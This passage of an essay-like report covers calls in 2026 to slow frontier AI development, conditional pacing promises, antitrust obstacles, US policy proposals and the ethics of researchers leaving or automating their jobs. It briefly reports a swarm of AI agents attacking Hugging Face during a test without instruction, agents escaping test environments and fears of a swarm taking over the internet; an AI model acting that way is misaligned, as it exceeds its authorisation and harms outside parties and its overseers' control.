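On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must now improve their models more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had told them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

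He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the objection that waiting only postpones the benefits of AI, but only if companies spend the extra time on safety.

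His plan has three parts:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

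Amodei committed Anthropic only to embedded evaluators, a commitment that doesn't require the company to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and made the same commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't endorse any specific policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that laboratories already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody buys a dangerous product. Askell and colleagues think this incentive is weaker in AI than in most industries.

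### Promises that depend on what others do

A laboratory that would slow down only if its rivals did can promise to do so on that condition. But if every laboratory waits for another to start, none will. They can avoid this by setting a date. Suppose four laboratories each declare that from 1 March they will stop increasing the computing power they give their research agents, provided all four have made the same declaration by then. None has to stop before the others, and if one refuses, the other three aren't bound to stop and so lose no ground.

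Researchers could make similar promises to one another. A trustee might collect signed promises to decline a certain kind of work, and publish them only if 300 of the 400 people who do that work sign. Until then, no employer would know whom to punish. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" stayed anonymous even though signing committed them to nothing, so secrecy would probably matter much more for a promise to decline work.

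Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives a reason to think researchers have real bargaining power. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always take more interest in those practices. This is his own account and it makes Anthropic look good, but it is consistent with the enormous sums companies pay for researchers. The power may not last, because a walkout would harm a laboratory much less if agents came to do most of the research. People who favour joint action therefore have a reason to act soon.

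Anyone who makes a conditional promise also has to say what "pace" means. Slowing it could mean smaller training runs, fewer research agents or a delay before a new model may help build the next one. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not slow automated research, because a laboratory could keep using its best model internally.

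How closely people need to check each other depends partly on how long the agreement will last. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma arrive every month. Compared with pacing together, a laboratory that secretly races gains one point a month until its rival notices and races too, then loses one point a month. If the rival takes three months to notice, the laboratory benefits from cheating only if the agreement had less than six months left when it started. An agreement with a known end date is therefore weak in its final months. Cheating on automated research could also give a laboratory a lead that others never make up, which would make quick detection more important than it is in this example.

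Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and restraint on all sides. Verifying such a deal for AI would require access to laboratories' internal records. An outsider may be able to see a new data centre from the air, but can't tell whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to run research agents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the first attempt at this kind of checking. In October, METR staff began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings,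 but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted information.

Those terms are better than the significant control over publication that, according to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought. But the companies still choose their evaluators. A conditional promise also needs evaluators at every company that makes it, because Anthropic can't rely on OpenAI's restraint if only Anthropic admits them. Even then, outside evaluators can't make a company keep its word, and Anthropic publicly dropped its pledge to pause.

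### Why pacing together may be illegal

Two companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, including many agreements to reduce output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, advice from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that pacing could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research cover it only partly. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

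Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

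Kanter's point holds for some kinds of cooperation. If one laboratory finds that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, it can probably warn the others, much as companies share information about cyberattacks under a 2014 policy statement. But pacing requires agreements about the speed of development or the timing of releases, which, according to Mondaq, the statement doesn't necessarily cover.

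Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat laboratories that agreed to slow down. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the laboratories have made their legal position harder by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have agreed on safety procedures and treated any delay as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. Regulators fear collusion like that of several carmakers in Europe, which worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The carmakers agreed to do less for the public, whereas laboratories that slowed down for safety would be doing more, but a regulator looking at two companies that have both delayed a product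 might find it hard to tell whether they did so for safety or to avoid competing.

The companies have some lawful options. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement. Each can publish its own conditions and act on them independently, though a public offer to rivals might look like an invitation to collude. They can also ask the government to impose a limit on everyone, since American law generally lets competitors lobby together. That may be one reason "Pacing the Frontier" is a request to Washington and contains no promises between the staff of rival companies. Workers have some protection when they act together over pay and working conditions, but it is unclear whether this would cover refusing work because it endangers the public.

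### What governments have done

President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them trust each other but doesn't limit what either may build.

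On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary and doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. Its oversight makes it more likely that somebody will notice a dangerous model, but none of the layers limits the speed of development.

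Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a more drastic bill.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
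|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies check themselves and hire outsiders to check them too | In effect, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator could block dangerous models; the least prescriptive of the three | Revised bill |
| SAFE AI Act | The regulator would test advanced models and could block them | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
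| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development would pause until a new department had staff and safety rules; superintelligence would be illegal | In committee in both houses |

A law that governed only releases would not limit automated research inside a laboratory. Amodei addresses this in his November essay, where he wants legislation to include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing, as well as "speed limits" that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

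Democrats, who are generally keener on such laws, won both houses of Congress in November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats can't pass a strong law without Republicans. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), some sceptical Republicans are expected to help, but it will still be an uphill battle. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. By early December, nobody had agreed to a binding limit on pace.

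### Signing while building

Critics can fairly say that signing "Pacing the Frontier" lets researchers feel comfortable while they keep building. A researcher can sign it, tell her worried friends that she supports pacing, and return to making agents faster. Signing required little sacrifice from most people, since OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

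The charge is more serious against company leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower one. A leading company may gain from a general slowdown that preserves its lead. The most senior signatories also help decide how fast their companies move, so by Young's test of power, petitioning someone else is a small part of what they owe.

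The signatories' best answer is that following the present rules while campaigning to change them isn't hypocritical. Suppose a factory owner pours waste into a river because cleaner disposal would bankrupt her if her competitors kept polluting. If she campaigns for a law that would bind them all, and obeys it once it passes, she may be entirely sincere. The campaign can be useful even before it succeeds. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. People in a stag hunt lack this kind of knowledge about whether the others will cooperate.

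Whether this answer is enough depends on how much harm the factory does in the meantime. If the owner's waste makes the river slightly dirtier, most people would let her operate until the law changes, but if it kills somebody downstream every year, they would expect her to stop now, whatever her competitors did. Similarly, a researcher who thinks her own contribution to the danger is tiny can reasonably sign and keep working, but signing isn't enough to justify staying if she believes that automated research could kill everyone and her job is to speed it up.

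People can sign the same statement sincerely or for convenience, and only their later conduct can show which. Someone who sincerely wants to pace their work if others do should be able to say which others, for how long and on what evidence. Amodei has not fully done this. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and an agreement could address that concern. But he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe, which would still be objections even if every country joined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

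Accepting a disadvantage before others do is also good evidence. Anthropic did this when it let in METR's staff, although thezvi argues that laboratories, wanting to protect their intellectual property, have not given the full employee-like access they promised. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, though a company might do the same only to avoid another scandal.

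Support for a particular law reveals more about a company's motives than support for pacing in general. Amodei says federal rules should be a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with them shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. But large companies can bear the cost of such rules more easily than new companies can, so his proposals don't fully answer Ferguson.

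An ordinary researcher can't write her company's policy, but she could move to work on ways of verifying an agreement, decline projects whose only purpose is to make automated research faster, or promise to stop if enough of her colleagues do. She could also support the bills in Congress. If her employer's lobbyists try to weaken a bill that would create the tools she asked for in July, she could say publicly that they don't speak for her.

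## Does one researcher's departure change the outcome?

If too few colleagues will promise to stop together, a researcher can still leave by herself. Whether this would achieve anything depends on her counterfactual difference, the gap between what happens if she leaves and what happens if she stays. This is a separate question from whether she would be to blame for staying, or whether somebody will eventually build the technology.

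### A chain of replacements

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone who would save nine, so taking the job saves only one extra life a week.

The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so she can donate much of her salary. MacAskill argues that if another engineer would have caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because Sophie took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. An AI researcher could use this argument only if she does no more harm than her replacement would. Laboratories try to hire whoever will make the most progress, so if faster progress is dangerous, the argument is weakest for the best researchers.

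MacAskill assumes that many people compete for each job, though he concedes in a footnote that real replacements can be considerably more complicated. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with him, points out in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), that a replacement usually leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on. The effect of one person's choice is therefore the sum of the changes along the whole chain.

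Suppose laboratories A, B and C each employ a leading researcher, who contribute 10, 9 and 8 units of progress a year respectively. A's researcher leaves the field. A then hires B's researcher, B hires C's, and C looks for an outsider.

| | Before | After, if an outsider worth 7 joins C | After, if no outsider can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Laboratory B | 9 | 8 | 8 |
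| Laboratory C | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Whole field | 27 | 24 | 17 |

A loses only 1 unit, so its managers might hardly notice. The field loses 3 units, which is the difference between the researcher who left and the outsider at the end of the chain. If no outsider can do the work, the field loses 10, though A still loses only 1. So if a researcher asks her manager how easily he could replace her, even a truthful answer may badly understate her effect on the race.

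The effect of her leaving also depends on what she does next and what the outsider would otherwise have done. If he used to study AI safety at a university, safety research loses his work, but it gains hers if she moves into the field.

### Posts that nobody fills

When one person leaves a large labour market, the number of jobs usually falls by less than one. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the standard supply and demand model to work out the effect of one more person joining a field. Pay falls very slightly, employers create some extra work, and some other people go elsewhere, so the field gains between 0 and 1 jobs. These effects are reversed when someone leaves.

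The fraction depends on how strongly each side responds to pay. Suppose that when pay rises by 1%, employers cut hiring by d% and the number of willing workers grows by s%. One departure then removes d/(s + d) of a job. That is half a job if both sides respond equally, 0.2 of a job if workers respond four times as strongly as employers, and 0.8 of a job if employers respond four times as strongly as workers.

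In frontier AI, learning to lead a large training run takes years, so higher pay produces few new candidates quickly, which pushes the fraction towards 1. But a rich laboratory will raise its offer many times over rather than leave an important post empty, which pushes the fraction towards 0. If nobody outside the field is qualified, though, a higher offer only moves the vacancy to another laboratory.

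Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives another reason to expect a number close to 1. Some firms hire everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of positions. The person who seems to be next in line at such a firm would have been hired anyway, so a departure leaves the firm one person short. A commenter on the post replies that these firms probably raise their standards as a field gets more crowded and lower them when people leave, so newcomers would still make up part of the loss.

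Employers generally do try to replace people who leave. In *Jobs and Matches*, Schoefer and Mercan report that employers describe 56% of their vacancies as replacements for workers who quit. The Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement hiring means job vacancies beget more vacancies* adds that American employers seem to aim for particular staffing levels, presumably because giving a departing worker's tasks to colleagues is costly. This supports Todd's picture of a chain, but it doesn't show that the replacement is as good as the person who left, or that a laboratory doubling in size behaves like an average employer.

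Todd later gave the idea less weight. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he apologised that the organisation had sometimes oversimplified the idea and used it to partly defend harmful jobs. He had found that when the best candidate turns down a skilled job, the employer often hires nobody. He also pointed out that even if a replacement would have done half the harm, the other half of a large harm is still large.

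### What scarcity and poaching imply

Recruiters think very few people can do the most important work. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI hiring, quotes a headhunter who counts about 200 people in China able to lead large-scale pretraining. If he is right, each of them is about 0.5% of the country's supply. But he earns his living from the shortage, so he has a reason to exaggerate it. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, a head of engineering at one technology company says AI posts that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six or more. His company isn't a frontier laboratory, though, and the laboratories may fill their posts faster because they outbid companies like his.

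Pay is better evidence, since the people who set it lose money if they are wrong. *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor* (Wilkins) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees. The $100 million offers that Jasmine Sun mentioned are less certain. According to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI salaries, Sam Altman and an Anthropic co-founder both said Meta had made such offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size.

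Even a genuine offer of $100 million wouldn't mean that progress depends on the person who gets it. 宁 argues that a company bids according to what it would lose if a rival had her. Suppose laboratory B poaches A's researcher and keeps its own. A falls from 10 units of progress to 0 and B rises from 9 to 19, so A's lead of 1 unit becomes a lead of 19 for B. Both laboratories would pay a fortune over that change, but the field as a whole makes as much progress as before. Large offers are therefore good evidence of how much rivals want a researcher, but much weaker evidence of how far the whole field would slow down without her.

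Most people who leave a laboratory stay in the field. 钟 (2026) reports in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* that about 50 researchers and engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Meta within a year. In June 2026, Google DeepMind lost John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI within three days. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left the team that builds ByteDance's models, roughly 30 of them for Tencent. 宁 cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Laboratories can evidently survive high turnover, but these counts can't show whether the newcomers were as good as those who left.

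Moving to a rival may even speed up the field. Researchers take with them what the Chinese report calls "recipes", such as how to mix the training data and which experiments have already failed. The report credits Zhou Chang, who left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, with rapid progress there on models that handle images and video. Someone who leaves in protest for a more careful laboratory may still speed up overall progress, because two companies would then know what only one knew before.

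There is also some evidence that the chain of replacements can end with someone from outside the laboratories, at least for now. The Atlantic, which 钟 cites, counted more than 80 professors who had left American universities for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic over the past few years. But a professor who fills a vacancy at a laboratory stops training the students who might have filled later ones.

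### Contributions too small to notice

Even if nobody replaces a researcher who leaves, she may think her contribution was too small to matter. If 2,000 people contributed equally to a year of progress, each would account for a little over four hours of it.

Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in his 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003). He begins with an illusion of size. A gift to famine relief that saves one person does something everyone would think important in any other setting, but it looks like nothing next to a famine the donor can't end.

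Four hours can matter in the same way. About 7,000 people die worldwide every hour. If AI will one day prevent 1% of deaths, reaching that point four hours sooner saves about 280 lives, and a researcher who leaves gives up her share of that. If she thinks AI is more likely to kill people than to save them, four more hours to prepare may matter a great deal. In either case, the size of the field alone doesn't make her contribution trivial.

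Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and further votes change nothing. A power shortage has a discrimination threshold, a level below which people can't detect a difference. Someone who leaves a heater on may lengthen everyone's power cut by a hundredth of a second, which nobody notices, but the effect is real and grows with each additional heater.

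He argues that undetectable effects still count, and illustrates this with a story. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's meal. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the bandits still empty them all, though no villager could tell the difference that any one bandit made.

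Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch, just as in the first week. A bandit who stays at home saves a lunch's worth of beans, as long as no 101st bandit takes his place. In *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of class notes from Pomona College, a student objects that the principle may not go far enough, because each driver in Los Angeles does a share of the harm from its dirty air, but that share may be too small to make driving wrong.

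Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing a result equally among everyone involved can be a mistake when a fixed number of people is enough to achieve it. Suppose four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth must choose between helping them and saving ten other people by herself. If she joins, her equal share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the four would have saved all the miners without her, so by joining she lets ten people die. A researcher who estimates her effect by dividing her laboratory's progress by the number of staff may make the same mistake.

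Parfit agreed with Glover that people can't excuse themselves by spreading harm thinly. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button. Each press raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that even if no torturer individually harms anyone, each may act wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

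Shelly Kagan thought that ordinary reasoning about probability could deal with such cases. In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), he considered a butcher who orders 25 more chickens after every twenty-fifth sale. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average she is responsible for one chicken. Kagan argued that the torturers are in a similar position. If the victims end up in agony, some press of a button must have made a difference they could feel, and any torturer's press might be that one.

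Julia Nefsky replied the same year that there may be no such press. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never stops it from being a heap, though removing all of them does. Pain may be vague in the same way, with no single step at which it becomes noticeably worse. In that case nobody has any chance of making the difference, and Kagan's calculation doesn't apply.

Nefsky's point about vagueness matters less for a laboratory, where thresholds can be sharp. Suppose a training run needs 15 specialists and the team has 20. Five can leave without effect, but if a sixth leaves, the run stops for 60 days. If a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that exactly five others will leave, the expected delay from her leaving too is three days. If she is sure that nobody else will leave, it is zero. A butcher passes his threshold after every 25 sales, but a laboratory may never come close to having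 too few staff to continue, so researchers can't assume that their chances average out as neatly as his customers' do.

In a later paper, "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it, as long as the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act. On this view, a resignation could help slow AI down if a slowdown is possible but might fail to happen partly because too few researchers resign. This gives a researcher a reason to leave, but Nefsky doesn't say how strong that reason is compared with, say, a colleague's need for the researcher's help on a safety test.

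### When one departure prompts others

Glover's own reply to the scientist who says someone else will make the chemical weapons relies mainly on the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do more useful research instead, while the other candidates probably don't choose their jobs for the good of society. Her refusal might also make the field slightly less respectable, and she could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits these effects won't always be enough. An unknown scientist in George's position might do more good by accepting the job.

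Side effects are much larger when they start what Glover calls a spiral. When a small party loses votes, people begin to think it can't win, so it loses more. A currency can collapse similarly when people sell because others are selling. A resignation could start a spiral if it made colleagues think that others shared their doubts, as in a stag hunt. Glover warns that people can seldom predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

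There seems to be no public case of a single resignation slowing a frontier laboratory. Some departures, and threats to depart, have had other effects:

| Case | What staff did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract end, and the Pentagon carried on with other companies |
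| OpenAI, 2020–21 | A group of senior staff left | They founded Anthropic |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman | The board reinstated him within days |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo resigned and refused to promise not to criticise the company, though he risked losing his equity | After press reports, OpenAI stopped enforcing such promises |

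Staff changed what their company did in the Google case and both of the later OpenAI cases. Only Kokotajlo did so by leaving more or less alone, and he changed a contract rather than the pace of research. The threat to quit OpenAI worked because nearly everyone joined it and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Departures may not slow the race, since the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic gave it a major competitor.

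The effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. Dario Amodei called for slower development four days later, but he had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and gave other reasons for changing his mind. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Coxon affected the timing of Amodei's call.

Better evidence on losing one scientist comes from biology and medicine. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. In a later study, Azoulay and other colleagues found that after a star's death, researchers who had never worked with that person published about 8% more in the field, and these additional papers were especially likely to be influential. Losing one scientist can therefore change how much colleagues produce and who leads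 a field without necessarily slowing the field down. The effect on an AI laboratory could be smaller, because companies that can spend millions on a replacement don't usually employ biologists but do employ AI researchers.

### Whether leverage will expire

Researchers who automate their own work may also make it easier for a laboratory to do without them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued more generally in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that leaders have always needed many other people to cooperate, and that AI systems that could do those people's work would remove this check on leaders' power. Applying this to the staff of AI laboratories is an inference from their argument. 宁 makes the related point that very high salaries go to whoever does the task that currently limits progress, so the same person commands a lower salary when another task becomes the limit.

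The inference is plausible in the long run, but some researchers may gain leverage before then. In the earlier example, a project needs eight weeks for coding and experiments and two weeks for deciding what to try. Suppose that losing a programmer makes the coding and experiments take 25% longer, and that losing the person who chooses the experiments makes deciding what to try take 50% longer.

| | If nobody leaves | If the programmer leaves | If the person who chooses experiments leaves |
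|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 11 weeks |
| AI does the coding and experiments instantly | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| AI does everything instantly | No time | No time | No time |

Before automation, losing the programmer slows the laboratory more than losing the person who chooses the experiments. Once AI does the programmer's work, her resignation has little effect, but losing the person who chooses the experiments would cut the laboratory's output from 26 projects a year to about 17. That person keeps this leverage until AI can also choose well. Anthropic's models aren't yet good at choosing experiments when the human researcher has already made a strong choice, so the middle row is closer to the present than the last row.

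If so, leverage is moving from the many engineers who write code to a smaller number of senior people who decide what to try. The senior people can do more by refusing, but they also tend to own the most shares. Engineers who hope to use their leverage collectively have less time to do so.

When laboratory A replaces a departing researcher by hiring one from B, B has a gap to fill. An AI agent could take over at A without leaving another post empty. If the agent were worth 9 units, the field would lose 1 unit instead of 3, and if it were worth 10, the field would lose nothing. The agent would need chips that A could have used for something else, so a shortage of computing power would preserve some of the staff's leverage for longer.

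A researcher who builds an agent to automate her own work helps make herself replaceable, and she can't undo this by leaving. Suppose she would finish the agent in June, while a colleague starting from her notes in January would need until September. Leaving in January would delay the agent by three months, but by July it would be finished and would keep working without her. Her claim that she is replaceable may be false when she first makes it and later become true because of her own work.

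This gives her a reason to decide early, though not necessarily to leave early. If her job is to choose experiments and nobody else can do it as well, she may have more influence next year than now. If she writes code that agents will soon write equally well, she probably won't.

### What would settle the question

The laboratories already hold most of the records that could show how much departures matter.

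| What to check | Departures matter more if | Departures matter less if |
|---|---|---|
| How long a senior post stays empty, and who fills it | It stays empty for months, or a rival's researcher fills it and leaves a gap there | Someone equally good joins from outside the field within weeks |
| Whether a team's projects slip after a resignation, compared with similar teams that lost nobody | They slip and never catch up | They stay on schedule |
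| Whether colleagues quit or turn down similar work after a public resignation | More do so than usual | The rate doesn't change |
| How far research slows when most of the staff are on holiday | It slows as much each year | It slows less each year as agents improve |

The second comparison would be misleading if people tend to resign from projects that are already failing. Long illnesses and parental leave would be a fairer test, because their timing seldom depends on training runs. An analyst should also separate researchers who joined a rival from those who left the field, since only the second group reduces the total work going into the race. METR's staff at Anthropic could ask for these figures and publish them without naming anyone. The holiday figures would be the most urgent, because researchers could learn from them how much longer a refusal could have any effect.

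## The researcher's own job and other people's jobs

If a researcher's agent works well enough, she may lose both her job and her bargaining power. She might think this makes her work easier to defend, since she asks nothing of other people that she doesn't accept for herself.

### What researchers say about automating themselves

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. They generally kept design and strategy for themselves, though many said this boundary kept moving as the models improved.

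Many didn't know what their careers would look like in a few years. One described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic for now but expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". Others planned to specialise, or expected to spend their time managing agents. Money wasn't their only worry. One, who had been programming for 25 years, said feeling competent at it was a core part of the job's satisfaction.

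Some worried more about other people. One engineer was optimistic about the profession but feared for junior developers. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude, but admitted that the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

These interviews show that staff at a laboratory have thought about replacing themselves, but they don't show how common each view is. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins with a request for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged complaints to an employer that sells Claude. Anthropic also interviewed the first 53 people who responded, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The best model the interviewees had was Claude Opus 4, which is much weaker than today's models.

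Scientists in other fields sounded calmer a few years earlier. *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research* (Douglas, 2025) analyses interviews with 16 researchers at Australia's national science agency, in fields such as synthetic biology and conservation. Several valued robots for taking over tedious work and leaving them more time to plan experiments. One who builds such systems said the systems wouldn't completely replace "our base level technicians and chemists". Another thought not automating was the bigger risk, because a lab without robots could easily fall behind. Race dynamics can therefore affect scientists who aren't trying to build superintelligence.

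Five of the 16 researchers Douglas interviewed said that automation didn't change researchers' responsibilities. They meant the responsibility to do good science and check the results, which is different from responsibility for a technician's job. Douglas's two main themes were whether people can understand an AI system's decisions and whether humans keep a significant role in research. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, before the participants had much experience of large language models, so they are poor evidence of what scientists think now. Douglas also didn't interview technicians, who might have given a different account of how safe their jobs were.

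### "I accept this for myself"

Suppose a researcher expects her AI agents to replace her, along with clerks in thousands of offices. She argues that she is entitled to put others out of work because she accepts losing her own job.

The researcher's willingness to lose her own job counts for something. She isn't making an exception of herself, and her willingness is some evidence that she sincerely thinks the change is worth it. But she can consent only for herself, and risking her own job doesn't entitle her to risk other people's.

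The two losses are also unequal, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Researcher | Clerk aged 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay she loses | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| Savings | $1 million | $2,000 |
| Living costs | $10,000 a month | $2,500 a month |
| How long her savings last | More than eight years | Less than a month |
| Gain on her shares if the agents succeed | $3 million | Nothing |

The same circumstances that end the researcher's salary raise the value of her shares by six years' pay. The shares therefore insure her against losing her job, which is one reason people who fear joining a "permanent underclass" want to work at a laboratory. A junior engineer who has a work visa and no savings is closer to the clerk's position, but still can't consent on the clerk's behalf.

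A defender of the researcher can reply that nobody needs consent to displace a worker. A baker may open a better shop without asking the baker across the road, even if the new shop bankrupts him. This is a good reply, but it makes the researcher's acceptance of losing her own job irrelevant. If ordinary competition permits her work, she may do it even if she would hate to lose her job. If it doesn't, her willingness to lose her job won't make up for other workers' lack of consent.

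The comparison between AI and the new bakery depends on what happens to those who lose out. People tolerate competition partly because a bankrupt baker can usually find other work and can buy the better bread himself. If AI systems took over most kinds of work at once, displaced workers might have no other work and little money to buy what the systems produced.

Having her own job at stake may still help a researcher act well. She has a reason to take displacement seriously, and by Iris Marion Young's test of interest she shares a cause with the clerk. But the risk to her own job doesn't give her any authority over the clerk's job.

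### Who has lost work so far

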